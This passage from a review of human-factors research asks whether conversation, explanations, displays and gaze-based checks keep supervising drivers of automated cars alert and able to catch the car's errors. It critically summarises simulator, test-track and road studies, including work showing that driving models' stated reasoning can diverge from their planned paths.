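Mahajan, Large and colleagues did measure takeovers in their 2021 paper, *Exploring the effectiveness of a digital Voice Assistant to maintain driver alertness*. In a Level 3 simulator experiment, 24 people each drove for about 30 minutes with a voice assistant and 30 minutes without it. The experimenter played the assistant's recorded messages, which covered topics such as traffic, weather and navigation. The assistant started a new exchange about every three minutes, and most exchanges lasted 30 to 60 seconds.

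Participants reported less sleepiness with the assistant, and their pupils were larger, which is a sign of alertness. Six people nodded off during the drive without it, and none did with it. With the assistant, participants also looked more often at the road, the rear-view mirror, traffic signals and roadside objects in the last minute before the takeover request.

But the assistant made no significant difference to the average time drivers took to get their hands on the wheel, feet on the pedals and eyes on the road. With it, they reached the wheel sooner but the pedals later. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that drivers may have felt no need to hurry to the pedals because the assistant had already told them about the speed limit and the pedestrian crossing ahead.

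That advance information makes the other results harder to interpret. Drivers who are told about a crossing have a reason to look for it, whether or not the earlier conversation made them more alert. A fairer test would give the same warning to drivers who had not been talking to an assistant.

The ten people who talked most had their hands on the wheel 1.33 seconds sooner than the nine who talked least. Talking may prepare drivers to take over, but people chose how much to say, and those who answered readily may have been quicker anyway. The two groups reported similar sleepiness, so listening alone may help, although earlier research on pilots suggested that conversation keeps people alert only if they take an active part.

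*Exploring the benefits of conversing with a digital voice assistant*, by Mahajan, Large and colleagues, reports a more favourable result. Using a statistical model that accounted for other influences on takeover time, they found that the assistant made a timely takeover 39% more likely. "Timely" refers to how soon drivers were ready at the controls, not how safely they drove afterwards. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* describes this as a follow-up study that found more successful takeovers, but the study seems to have used the same 24 people and the same two drives, so it is not independent confirmation.

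Large, Burnett and colleagues, earlier collaborators of Mahajan and colleagues, had found similar effects on sleepiness in manual driving. In their 2018 simulator study, *Driven to Discussion*, 23 people followed a car along a quiet motorway for two half-hour drives in the afternoon. During one drive, the participants talked to "Vid", supposedly a prototype digital assistant but actually an actor speaking in a slightly computerised voice, about things like their calendar, shopping and the traffic ahead.

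Participants rated their sleepiness at an average of 2.86 on a seven-point scale after the drive with Vid, compared with 3.91 after the drive without him. They also wandered less within their lane and reported a lower workload with Vid, whereas Mahajan's participants reported a higher workload with the assistant. Large and colleagues suggest their drivers needed less effort to stay awake when they had someone to talk to.

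Talking still takes effort. *Assessing Cognitive Demand* (Large, Burnett and colleagues, 2016), an earlier simulator study, found that talking to an assistant was about as demanding as a hands-free phone call, although Mahajan and colleagues cite it as showing that the assistant is less demanding. Talking to the assistant and talking on the phone were both less demanding than a memory task in which people had to keep recalling earlier digits.

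The topic of conversation matters as well. Mahajan and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Saxby and others in which drivers had 30-second phone conversations about their experience of crashes. The conversations upset them and did not relieve the fatigue caused by automation.

### Language models, trivia and games

*Small Talk, Big Impact?* also describes a 2024 simulator study by Huang and others in which drivers talked to a language-model agent. Electrical recordings from the scalp showed more arousal when drivers talked to the agent than when they did not, whether the conversations were frequent or infrequent. These recordings are a more direct measure than sleepiness ratings, but a driver can be aroused without paying attention to the road.

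Games can also give an underloaded driver something to do. In a 2019 simulator study, Bier and others compared a game of trivia questions related to the driving task, a human co-driver and a control condition. According to *Small Talk, Big Impact?*, both the game and the co-driver delayed fatigue, and the game kept people more engaged over time. Steinberger and others found in 2017 that challenges, scores and feedback on speed control relieved boredom in simulated driving.

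A game could be better than ordinary conversation if a supervising driver has to watch the road to win, for example by earning points for noticing signs or merging cars. But an engaging game could also make the driver care more about the score than the traffic, or draw their eyes away from hazards, as Mishler and Chen's road questions may have done.

### Feeling awake and spotting hazards

In the three agent studies with the fullest results, people felt less sleepy after talking, but the evidence that they responded better is much weaker.

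| Study | Setting and participants | Sleepiness with the agent | Takeover or hazard response |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Small Talk, Big Impact?* | Test track, Level 3, 40 people | Lower | Not reported |
| Mahajan and colleagues, *Exploring the effectiveness* | Simulator, Level 3, 24 people | Lower | No significant change in average takeover time |
| Large and colleagues, *Driven to Discussion* | Simulator, manual driving, 23 people | Lower | Earlier response to a possible hazard, but no statistical test |

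The hazard in Large and colleagues' study was a pedestrian who walked out from behind a car parked on the hard shoulder but did not enter the road. Drivers who had been talking to Vid lifted their foot from the accelerator an average of 170 metres before reaching the parked car. The other drivers, on average, did so only after passing it. The difference is large, but the event happened only in the second drive, leaving about 11 people in each condition, which the researchers considered too few for a statistical test.

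Drivers were also not talking when the pedestrian appeared. Large and colleagues had ended the conversation beforehand by faking a lost signal, to avoid distracting them. Mahajan and colleagues likewise stopped the conversation a minute before the takeover request. Both studies therefore measured responses shortly after talking, whereas Young and colleagues measured responses during a commentary and found a delay. The findings are compatible, since talking could make drivers more alert but also slow their responses until they stop talking.

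On a real road, a car cannot always end a conversation before a hazard appears. It could stay silent near junctions and roadworks, but the automation can fail without warning anywhere. If the car talked for one minute in every ten and hazards were equally likely at any time, about a tenth of them would occur during conversation. Whether talking would be worthwhile depends on how much it helped the driver during the other nine minutes, which none of these studies measured.

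They also did not test whether conversation prevents an expectation mismatch. An agent that relieves sleepiness may do little for an alert driver who expects the car to avoid an obstacle. It might even worsen the mismatch if its fluent voice makes the car seem more capable than it is. A Level 2 experiment would need to measure what drivers do when the car fails without warning, both during a conversation and at various times after it.

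### How long the effect lasts

In *Small Talk, Big Impact?*, participants last rated their sleepiness only about a minute after the two-minute conversation ended, if it began at the start of the lap. The researchers ask how long the benefit lasts. Mahajan and colleagues repeated the conversation every few minutes, so their results don't show this either. One of their participants said that the assistant helped only while it was talking, and that relying on it then made them drowsier.

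If the effect fades quickly, the agent will have to talk often, which may annoy people. Some of Mahajan's participants complained about frequent interruptions, and one participant in the test-track study wanted no more than two or three minutes of conversation every 20 minutes. An experiment could find a workable interval by giving everyone the same conversation and then testing different groups after 1, 5, 10 and 20 minutes.

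The novelty may wear off too. One of Large's participants was "almost excited" to try out what Vid could do. Everyone in these studies used the agent for only one session. Regular users might learn to give the agent a stock answer, such as "just trees", without looking, much as the Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel.

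## Does it help when the car explains its actions, limits and errors?

With system commentary, the car says or shows what it detects, what it will do and why. This might correct expectation mismatches like those in the Volvo experiments. A voice agent that chats about the scenery may keep a driver awake, but it doesn't tell the driver what the car has failed to detect.

The messages a car can give fall into four kinds.

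| Message | Example | What a supervising driver could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| What the car detects | A box drawn around the vehicle ahead | Which objects the car can respond to |
| What it is about to do | "Accelerating to 80" | Whether its next move suits the road |
| Why | "No vehicle ahead" | Whether the move is based on a mistake |
| What it got wrong or cannot do | "May not detect stationary vehicles" | Where to expect trouble |

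The Tesla in Culver City sped up because it no longer detected anything to follow. If it had announced "Accelerating, no vehicle ahead", it would have described its plan correctly but the road wrongly, and a driver who noticed the mismatch might have braked. He would have had three or four seconds to hear the message, look and act. Commentary on errors cannot report an object the car has failed to detect, so the Tesla could not have announced that it had missed a fire truck.

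### From an instructor's commentary to a car's sentence

In *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022) recorded an advanced driving instructor commentating as he drove around London, and analysed three hours of the commentary. He usually said what he had observed, then what he planned to do, and added general remarks once the car was moving steadily. When a lot was happening, he picked out what was most relevant. He also described what would have happened if he had acted differently, such as getting stuck behind another vehicle if he had tried to pass a bus.

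The researchers labelled the video by hand, noting what was in the car's lane and the lanes beside it, the state of the traffic lights, and the car's next planned action. They used 2,755 labelled frames to train and test a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The model predicted whether the car was stopping, moving on or changing lanes.

In one scene, the car was stopping at a red light behind a stationary vehicle. The program turned this into a sentence as follows:

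1. It read the labels: a stopped vehicle in the lane, a light that was not green, and a plan to move on next.
2. The forest predicted that the car would stop.
3. The program took one of the trees that had predicted a stop and traced the conditions that led to that answer.
4. It scored how much each condition had contributed, and kept the strongest one and any others that came close. Here only the traffic light remained.
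5. It matched the condition and the action to a stock of English phrases and produced "Traffic light is not green on ego's lane, so ego stops." ("Ego" is the engineers' name for the car itself.)

The program could also work out what would have to change, and it reported that the car would move if the light were green and the lane were free.

The forest classified 75% of the test frames correctly. That figure may overstate its accuracy, because the researchers picked test frames at random and some probably came from the same manoeuvres as the training frames. It did worse on lane changes. In one clip the car was moving into the right lane, but the program classed it as driving straight on and gave a green light as the reason.

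Twenty British drivers rated explanations of a car's actions in twelve four-second clips. On average, 14 of the 20 called the explanation of a stop correct, but only two or three did so for a change to the right lane. A supervising driver would probably most want an explanation for an unexpected lane change.

The instructor was driving, and the program had no access to his reasons. It learned which conditions tended to go with which actions. In an automated car, the same method would give a plausible reason for whatever the car did, but the driving software might have acted on a different one. The raters judged short videos, so the study did not test whether commentary keeps drivers attentive.

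### Saying what the car will do, and why

The best-known experiment on the wording of such messages involved very little automation. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested 64 Stanford students aged 18 to 27 in a simulator. The students steered and controlled their own speed for about half an hour, and the car braked by itself only when a collision threatened. About a second before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking" (the "how" message), another heard "Obstacle ahead" (the "why" message), a third heard both in one sentence, and a fourth heard nothing.

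The groups differed on only one of six measures of driving, which included collisions and speeding. Students who heard only "Car is braking" ran over the edge of the road 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who heard both messages. Hearing only "Obstacle ahead" made no difference compared with silence. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made drivers passive, as if the car had taken charge of the steering too.

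This is weak evidence. If the messages had no effect, there would still be about a 6% chance of a result this strong on at least one of six independent measures. The students were also driving the car themselves, so any benefit may not carry over to people who are only supervising it.

The students accepted the car more when the message included a reason. They steered most safely with the combined message, but it also made them the most anxious and annoyed. The anxiety finding is uncertain because the averages in the paper run in the opposite direction to the scale it describes. Koo and colleagues recommend giving both messages in critical situations and only the reason at other times, but one difference in lane keeping is weak evidence for that advice.

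The timing of an explanation affects trust. Newman, in *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?*, describes a 2019 simulator study led by Lionel Robert at the University of Michigan. The car operated at Level 4, so it could complete a trip without help except in a few situations. When it met an event such as an approaching police vehicle or a car stopped on the shoulder, it either explained its plan beforehand, explained its action afterwards, gave no explanation, or asked permission to act.

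Explanations increased trust only when they came before the action, and participants liked that version best. They thought the car that asked permission was less intelligent. Their anxiety and mental workload were the same in all four versions. None of these measures of attitude or effort indicates whether a driver would have caught a mistake.

At Level 2, a better reason to explain beforehand is that the driver still has time to object. A car can announce a planned lane change many seconds ahead, but it may be able to give only a second's notice when it brakes for someone who has just stepped into the road.

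### Making a missed hazard visible

A car can't point out a hazard it hasn't detected, but it can display everything it has detected and leave the driver to notice what is missing. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tried this in *From Awareness to Intent* with 48 drivers aged 23 to 42 in a moving-base simulator with Level 2 automation. The simulator overlaid the information on the view of the road, as an augmented-reality head-up display would.

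| Display | In normal driving | During a silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | Road only | Road only |
| Detections | Coloured boxes and labels on vehicles, pedestrians and signals | No box on the hazard |
| Planned path | A green line showing the next 3 to 5 seconds, with a shaded stopping zone | The line runs through the hazard |
| Both | Boxes and line | No box on the hazard, and the line runs through it |

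Twelve drivers used each display, half by day and half by night. Each driver experienced six silent failures on one loop through a town. Three of the hazards were in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light, and three were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car.

Drivers took over in about 85% of the 218 events that the researchers analysed, with an average of 1.1 seconds to spare. Darkness and hidden hazards made them much less likely to take over in time. The displays had clearer effects on what drivers reported than on what they did:

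- Drivers who saw the detections rated their awareness of the situation 0.6 points higher than those with no display. The average rating was 5.2, and the highest was 7.
- Drivers who saw the planned path gave trust ratings 16 points higher than those with no display, and drivers who saw both gave ratings 21 points higher. The average trust rating was 46.
- No display had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over.

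Wang and colleagues argue that all three displays helped indirectly, by raising awareness, which in turn made a successful takeover more likely. When the direct and indirect estimates are added together, the detections show a net benefit, but for the planned path the two estimates cancel almost exactly. Only 12 drivers saw each display, so the uncertainty is wide enough to hide a real effect in either direction. Still, the planned path raised trust substantially with no sign of an overall gain in takeovers, which is the main concern with a display that makes a car look competent.

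The indirect effect also depends on ratings drivers gave after each event, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings. They also describe a "night-time vigilance effect" in which drivers were more aware after dark, but their table shows lower awareness at night.

Showing both kinds of information produced lower awareness than showing the detections alone, perhaps because it cluttered the view. Boxes could also draw the driver's eye to objects the car has already detected, and away from the one it missed. A missing box is easier to overlook than a line that runs through a pedestrian.

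The experiment also favoured the displays because the researchers scripted the failures, so a missing box always meant that the car had missed a real hazard. A production car may leave many harmless objects unmarked, and drivers would then soon stop treating a missing box as a warning. But the participants had practised with a silent failure and then met six more in one drive, so they may have needed the display less than a commuter whose car rarely errs.

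### When the explanation is wrong

A mistaken explanation can reveal that the car has misread the road. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) studied how people react to such explanations in an online experiment with 232 Americans, most of them young. Participants watched simulated drives of 10 to 30 seconds as if they were passengers in a fully automated car. They saw each scenario three times, with the same correct driving but a different spoken and written explanation each time.

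| Explanation as the car brakes for a pedestrian | Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | Would rely on it instead of taking control | Confidence in its driving (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" | 4.6 | 37% | 5.2 |
| "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road" | 3.5 | 24% | 3.7 |
| "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road" | 2.7 | 16% | 2.8 |

The sentences are examples, and the figures are averages over all 24 scenarios in the analysis. Wrong explanations lowered people's opinion of the driving, even though the driving had not changed. Confidence fell further when the car described a move that would have caused a crash.

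This reaction is reasonable, though it surprised Kaufman and colleagues. A car that calls a pedestrian a cyclist may have misidentified the pedestrian, and next time the mistake could affect its braking. The lost confidence is bad for a carmaker, but it could help a driver who must supervise the car, since all the Volvo drivers who crashed had reported high trust in theirs.

However, these participants only had to watch the road and judge the explanation, and seeing three versions of every scene made the errors obvious. Kaufman and colleagues cite work outside driving by Cabitza and others, in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system. A driver who is looking at a phone and hears "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" may well accept it without looking up. Wrong explanations therefore probably reduce trust only among drivers who are already watching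 the road. The study measured opinions and stated choices, so it does not show whether anyone became more watchful.

### Fluent commentary from driving models

Omeiza's program assembled its sentences from a fixed set of phrases. Newer systems use vision-language models, which take in images and generate text freely. *Toward Automatic Safe Driving Instruction* (2025) explores models that receive video of the road and the driver. Such models could in principle tailor advice to what the driver has missed.

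*NARRATE* (Yousefi Zadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) aims to supply better examples for such models. It collected explanations of 2,050 driving events from 35 experienced drivers and instructors in Brisbane. The participants explained their own decisions, either during the drive or while watching a replay, whereas most earlier collections contain explanations written afterwards by observers or software. The researchers marked the parts of each explanation that described what the driver saw, what it meant and what might happen next. Models trained on the collection could learn to recognise these parts, but generating good explanations remained difficult.

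People tend to like the explanations that newer models produce. In a user study for *UniDrive* (2026), a model that describes risks on the road, 25 drivers aged 20 to 32 strongly preferred its explanations to those of other models. The study tested whether the explanations sounded useful, but a convincing explanation can still misdescribe what the car is about to do.

This is a danger with vision-language-action models, which write out their reasoning and then produce a path for the car to follow. Several studies from 2026 suggest that the written reasoning often has little influence on the path, even though it looks like the cause.

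In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) rewrote the reasoning of four driving vision-language-action models and let each continue from the altered text. For example, they replaced a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian with one saying the way was clear. If the path followed from the reasoning, it should have changed a lot, but it changed much less than when the researchers blanked out the cameras.

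Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, found the same weakness in a dangerous situation. They placed a stationary obstacle in the lane ahead of a simulated car controlled by Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA's driving model, and 58% of the paths the model generated ran into it. The model's internal representation of the scene included the obstacle, since a simple decoder could tell from it, almost without error, whether one was there. But the planned speed depended mainly on how fast the car had been going.

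The researchers then turned a stopped vehicle eight metres ahead across the lane. The share of the model's reasoning texts that included an instruction to stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the distance it planned to travel changed by only 41 centimetres. At that range most of the plans already included hard braking, though too late, so the distance had less room to change than this contrast suggests. In recordings of ordinary driving, where nothing required the car to brake, only 2.5% of its paths ran into a stationary object. The mismatch between the model's reasoning texts and its planned paths was therefore greatest in the rare emergencies in which a supervising driver has to step in.

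If a car read this reasoning aloud, it could announce that it was stopping for an obstacle while driving into it. For a driver with the Volvo drivers' expectations, that would be worse than silence, because it would confirm the belief that the car was handling the situation. None of these studies tested commentary on people supervising a car, so how often it would mislead them is unknown.

Better training could narrow the gap between a model's stated reasoning and the path it predicts. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), the models that predicted paths most accurately were among the most likely to give reasoning that did not fit those paths. Training a model for consistency improved the match but made its paths about 5% less accurate. *Commit2Drive* (2026) describes monitors that compare the text with the path while the car is driving and flag or reject a mismatch.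 A carmaker could use such a flag to prompt the driver to watch the road. But these monitors cannot catch a hazard that neither the text nor the path accounts for.

### Telling drivers what the car cannot do

A carmaker can also explain a system's limits before the drive. In the Volvo experiments, even a half-hour class on those limits did not prevent crashes. In a larger American study, researchers examined what happens when the system is described incorrectly.

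Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, tested 96 drivers aged 24 to 54 in a 2015 Infiniti Q50 with modified steering automation. The more capable version kept the car centred in the lane and handled most curves. The weaker version let the car drift from side to side and could not take curves without help. The researchers used a video and a briefing to tell half the drivers that they would rarely need to intervene, and the other half that they would probably have to. For half of each group, the description did not match the car they drove.

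The drivers covered 36 miles of public road and then drove laps of a test track, where the researchers asked them to text, watch videos or just drive. Halfway through the laps, each driver faced one of two events without warning. Either a safety driver with hidden controls in the back seat steered the car over the right-hand lane marking, or the vehicle in front swerved away to reveal a slow one.

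On the public road, the odds that a driver had both hands off the wheel for most of a 15-second sample were about three times higher after the optimistic training, though the true ratio could be anywhere from one (no difference) to about nine. The car's actual ability had no detectable effect, even though drivers of the weaker version could feel it wandering, so the training evidently influenced them more than 45 minutes of experience did.

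Training had a smaller effect on where drivers looked. It made no difference on the public road. On the track, drivers of the capable car who had received the optimistic training looked away for an extra 6% of the time, or about one more second in every 15.

Neither training nor capability changed how quickly the surprise events ended. This was a crude measure, because in the slow-vehicle event the car's cruise control could slow the car without the driver's help. Several drivers were watching the road but chose not to brake, and told the researchers they had wanted to "see what the car would do." A driver who makes the same choice when approaching a stationary fire truck may find that the car does not brake.

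An accurate description therefore seems worth giving, mainly because an exaggerated one encourages drivers to let go of the wheel. Warning drivers about too many problems also has drawbacks. Russell and colleagues cite a 2013 simulator study of adaptive cruise control by Beggiato and Krems, in which some drivers read about problems that never occurred. These drivers worked out what the system could do, but it took them more effort, and they trusted and accepted it less than drivers who had received a correct description.

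### After an error

Russell's drivers were slightly more attentive after experiencing an error. They looked away from the road for 3% less of the time overall and 8% less while a video was playing, and they were less likely to take their hands off the wheel, even though the researchers had told them to expect no more surprises. Their trust in the steering did not fall significantly. Part of the change could be due to the passage of time, since every driver experienced the error at the same point in the session.

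An explanation might strengthen this effect or weaken it. The message "I did not detect the lane marking" could teach a driver to be careful where markings are worn, but it could also reassure the driver that the car can identify its mistakes and won't repeat them. In the Michigan study, explanations given after an action did little to increase trust, but those actions were not errors, and the study did not measure attention. No study has tested whether explaining an error keeps drivers watching the road.

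The car could also ask drivers to explain why they intervened. In its 2023 release notes for Full Self-Driving Beta, Tesla invited drivers to record a voice message about their experience after intervening. Tesla said this was to improve the software. No published experiment appears to have tested whether asking drivers why they intervened makes them more attentive afterwards.

Asking drivers why they intervened could help. A driver who has to say "it didn't see the cyclist" must work out what the car missed, and may look for the same failure next time. For *NARRATE*, Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues asked drivers very similar questions about what they had done, why, what they had noticed, and what could have happened otherwise. Their participants were driving manually, though, and the aim was to collect explanations. The researchers waited until a manoeuvre was complete and it was safe to talk,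 and left some events until after the drive. A car would also need to wait, because the seconds after an intervention are a bad time to ask questions.

A simple test would have drivers supervise a Level 2 car that makes occasional errors. After each intervention, the car would ask half of them what had gone wrong. An hour later, all of them would face a new silent failure. The test should also include a group that only hears the car's own explanation, to show whether any benefit comes from receiving the information or from putting it into words.

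## How can a car check that a driver has noticed something?

A warning or explanation only helps a driver who takes it in, and most cars have no good way to tell whether the driver has. A notice check is any test of whether the driver perceived a particular warning or hazard. It can fail in two ways. In a false pass, the system counts a hazard as noticed when the driver missed it, and may hold back a warning the driver needs. In a false alarm, the system counts a hazard as missed when the driver saw it, and gives an unnecessary warning.

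### From a nudge of the wheel to a change of speed

| Check | What a pass proves | Example of a false pass | Example of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering nudge or button press | The driver responded to a signal | A driver reading a phone nudges the wheel | A driver watching the road holds the wheel too lightly for the sensor |
| Eyes back on the road | The eyes point forwards | The driver glances up and takes in nothing | The driver is checking a mirror or a side street |
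| Glance at the particular object | The eyes pointed at it | The driver looks at a pedestrian while thinking about work | The driver saw the pedestrian from the corner of an eye |
| Correct answer about it | The driver knows something about it | The driver guesses, or looks only because of the question | The driver saw it but has forgotten, or is too busy to answer |
| Fitting change in driving | The driver acted in a way that suits the hazard | The driver slows for a bend just as a pedestrian appears | The driver saw the pedestrian and rightly decided to do nothing |

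The glance timers in cars now on sale go no further than the second row. A button press can be stronger evidence that the driver has noticed a hazard if the driver has to choose between buttons, for example by pressing left for a hazard on the left, because a reflex won't produce the right choice.

Drivers' answers to questions are better evidence than glances, but they are hard to collect in traffic, and drivers wouldn't tolerate a question about every pedestrian. *Modeling Drivers' Situational Awareness from Eye Gaze for Driving Assistance* (Biswas, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares two methods that don't require freezing a simulator. Daze asks about something the driver has just passed, such as whether there were any emergency vehicles at an accident. The driver answers on a screen, which takes their eyes off the road. The Situation Present Assessment Method asks aloud and times the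 answer, on the theory that people answer faster when they already know. A slow but correct answer may mean that the driver had to look first, so timing could help catch drivers who answer correctly without having noticed the thing before they were asked.

When a person drives manually, the most convincing sign that they have noticed something is an appropriate change in their driving. A car can rarely use this check in assisted driving, because a driver who supervises well does nothing for most of the trip. By the time the lack of a response is suspicious, it may be too late for a warning. Of the stronger checks, only checking whether the driver glanced at a particular object could run all the time without asking anything of the driver.

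### Matching a gaze to a road user

According to *SGAP-Gaze* (2026), researchers usually describe a driver's gaze in one of three ways: as a zone, such as the rear-view mirror; as a direction or a point in the scene; or as the object the driver is looking at. A check on individual hazards needs the object. It would work in five steps:

1. A camera facing the driver estimates the direction of gaze.
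2. A camera facing the road detects vehicles, pedestrians and other road users.
3. Software converts the gaze direction into a point in the road image and matches it to nearby objects, with an allowance for error.
4. For each object, the software updates an estimate of how likely the driver is to be aware of it.
5. It weighs that estimate against the danger, then suppresses, gives or strengthens a warning.

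In *Driver Gaze Target Identification via Gaze Estimation and Structured Driving Scene Understanding*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the first three steps using two ordinary cameras. Their gaze model was wrong by about 4° on average on two public collections of face images and by 10.5° on a third. At 30 metres, a 4° error is about two metres, enough to confuse a pedestrian with the car parked beside them.

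To reduce the error, the researchers had each participant look at 25 dots in turn, so the software could learn how that person's gaze and head position corresponded to points in the image. The software then scored each nearby object by how close its edge was to the estimated gaze point, and multiplied the score by a weight for the object's type: 1.5 for a person, 1.4 for a car, 0.8 for vegetation and 0.5 for the sky. The weights mattered most where several objects were about equally close.

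In the laboratory, participants looked at highlighted objects in still pictures of streets, and the system identified the right one 96.3% of the time. On recordings of 28 people driving on real roads, it was right for 79.9% of looks at cars, people, bicycles, signs and traffic lights. The second figure probably overstates how well the system would work in an ordinary car, because the researchers calibrated the system separately for each recording, using 30% of the frames of that recording and gaze data from special glasses the drivers wore.

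The weights also create a problem for a notice check. They reflect what drivers usually look at, which is reasonable for guessing the target of an average glance. Suppose the gaze point lands on a hedge 1° away from a pedestrian, and the distance score falls by 39% per degree. Based on distance alone, the hedge gets 62% and the pedestrian 38%. With the weights applied, the pedestrian scores higher, so a driver who was looking at the hedge is credited with noticing the pedestrian. A cautious notice check would leave the weights out, or even reverse them, because a false pass is more dangerous than an extra warning.

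### A pedestrian and a parked car

A small example with invented numbers shows how the last two steps could work. A car in assisted driving is travelling at 50 km/h (31 mph). Sixty metres ahead, a pedestrian stands at the kerb next to a parked car. The system starts by assuming a 20% chance that the driver is aware of either one. It also assumes that a driver who looks straight at an object has a 90% chance of being aware of it, which allows for looks that take nothing in. After each half-second look, it calculates:

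new estimate = (chance that the look was at this object × 90%) + (chance that it was not × old estimate)

| | Chance that the look was at the pedestrian / parked car | Estimated awareness of the pedestrian | Estimated awareness of the parked car | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any look | – | 20% | 20% | Get a warning ready |
| First look, between the two | 44% / 56% | 51% | 59% | Outline the pedestrian on the head-up display |
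| Second look, at the pedestrian | 85% / 15% | 84% | 64% | Hold back the chime |

After the second look, the car is still about 46 metres, or 3.3 seconds, from the pedestrian. If the driver had been looking at a phone instead, both estimates would have stayed at 20% and the system would have sounded the chime. The system doesn't warn about the parked car in either case, because the car's path already clears it.

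If the pedestrian steps into the road, the system should warn the driver no matter how high the estimate is. The Volvo drivers who hit a garbage bag in full view would have passed this check, so a system that relied on it would not have warned them.

An estimate also goes out of date once the driver looks away. In *Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance*, Biswas, Gideon and colleagues (2024) address this for forward-collision warnings, which alert a driver who is closing on the vehicle ahead. They assume that a driver who looks away imagines the other vehicle continuing at the speed it had when last seen. The more the vehicle has slowed since then, the earlier the warning comes. If it has sped up, the warning comes later. They tested the method on recordings of 60 real alerts, 32 of them involving distracted drivers, and concluded that it may reduce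 false alarms and improve timing.

When the estimate is low, the system could also try to draw the driver's gaze to the hazard. *Saliency-Based Attention Shifting* (2025) proposes doing this with sound and a head-up display, but the design has not yet been tested in an experiment.

### Seeing without looking

Gaze is an imperfect guide to awareness, because drivers can look at something without noticing it or notice it without looking at it. Vision is sharpest within about 2° of the point a person is looking at, and people can usually recognise objects up to about 5° away. Detail and colour fade beyond that, but drivers still use peripheral vision to stay in their lane and detect hazards, so a driver can notice a cyclist without ever looking at them.

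A driver can also look at something without taking it in. One cause is inattentional blindness. Another is that the eyes move in quick jumps, called saccades, during which people take in almost nothing new. If a driver's gaze sweeps across a pedestrian on its way to a shop window, the car may record a look at the pedestrian.

*Measuring Driver Perception* (Stapel, El Hassnaoui and Happee, 2020) compared where drivers looked with what they later recognised. Thirteen men, all staff or students at Delft University of Technology, drove a Toyota Prius manually on public roads and made 91 left turns at busy junctions. Four cameras tracked their eyes while others tracked the surrounding traffic. After each turn, the driver parked, looked at a set of pictures and tried to pick out the road users he had just encountered. On average, each set had about eight road users from that turn and twelve decoys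 photographed at the same junction on another day.

| Closest that the driver's gaze came to the road user | Number of road users | Share recognised afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2° | 355 | 35% |
| 2–5° | 103 | 31% |
| 5–10° | 83 | 25% |
| Over 10° | 165 | 18% |
| Decoys, which were not there | 1,074 | 7% |

Drivers were only about twice as likely to recognise a road user they had looked at directly as one that had stayed more than 10° from their gaze. Drivers also picked 7% of the decoys, so a few of the recognitions beyond 10° were probably lucky guesses, but guessing can't explain most of them. A statistical model that used eight measures of gaze predicted recognition correctly 72.8% of the time, compared with 70.7% for simply predicting that drivers would recognise nobody.

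Gaze was a much better indicator of which road users mattered. Drivers looked within 2° of 72.8% of the road users relevant to the turn, such as oncoming cars with priority, but only 27.8% of the others.

Drivers didn't recognise 65% of the road users they had viewed directly, but they may have seen them and then forgotten them. They waited about a minute before the test and rated its difficulty at 8.6 out of 10. Stapel and colleagues saw no unsafe driving, so they think drivers had seen many of these road users. The study is therefore good evidence that a gaze check will produce false alarms, but weak evidence about how often it will produce false passes. It also measured gaze only from side to side, so some of the looks counted as direct may have landed above or below the road user.

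The same data allow a rough estimate of how often such a system would interrupt drivers. If it gave an alert for every road user who stayed more than 10° from the driver's gaze, drivers would get 1.8 alerts per turn. They recognised 18% of those road users afterwards, so at least 18% of the alerts would have been unnecessary. Limiting alerts to relevant road users would cut them to 0.35 per turn, or about one every three turns. Filtering by relevance would therefore remove far more alerts than leaving out the road users that drivers later recognised. In this study, however, one of the researchers judged relevance by hand after the drive, whereas a car would have to do it in a fraction of a second.

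### Training a model on button presses

To train a model, Biswas and colleagues needed to know when a driver became aware of each road user. A memory test a minute later cannot show this, so they asked drivers to report it as it happened. Twenty people drove manually in a virtual-reality simulator. As soon as they noticed a road user, they pressed one of four buttons on the steering wheel to indicate its direction. Buttons on the left were for vehicles, and buttons on the right were for pedestrians and two-wheelers. The researchers labelled each road user "unaware" until the driver pressed the matching button and "aware" from then on.

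The 80 drives lasted about four minutes each, and every route included at least one dangerous event, such as a pedestrian stepping out unexpectedly. The simulator limited how many new road users could appear at a junction from the same direction at once, so that it was clear which one each press referred to.

The model receives one image marking where the road users are and another showing where the driver has looked in the past ten seconds. The second image shows the driver's gaze as dots that fade with age, and leaves out saccades, the rapid eye movements between points of focus. A neural network then labels every road user in the scene as noticed or unnoticed in a single pass, which takes 11 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor. The researchers tested it on 16 drives by people whose data they had not used for training.

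| Method | Correct labels | Share of "unnoticed" labels that were right | Share of unnoticed road users found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label everything "unnoticed" | 53.0% | 53% | 100% |
| Label as "noticed" anything the gaze touched in the past ten seconds | 46.9% | 41% | 54% |
| Earlier method based on hand-picked features | 65.5% | 66% | 69% |
| New model | 72.3% | 73% | 77% |

The simple rule, which counts a road user as noticed if the driver's gaze touched it, did worse than labelling every road user "unnoticed". This is the clearest evidence that a car should not judge whether a driver has noticed something only by whether they glanced at it.

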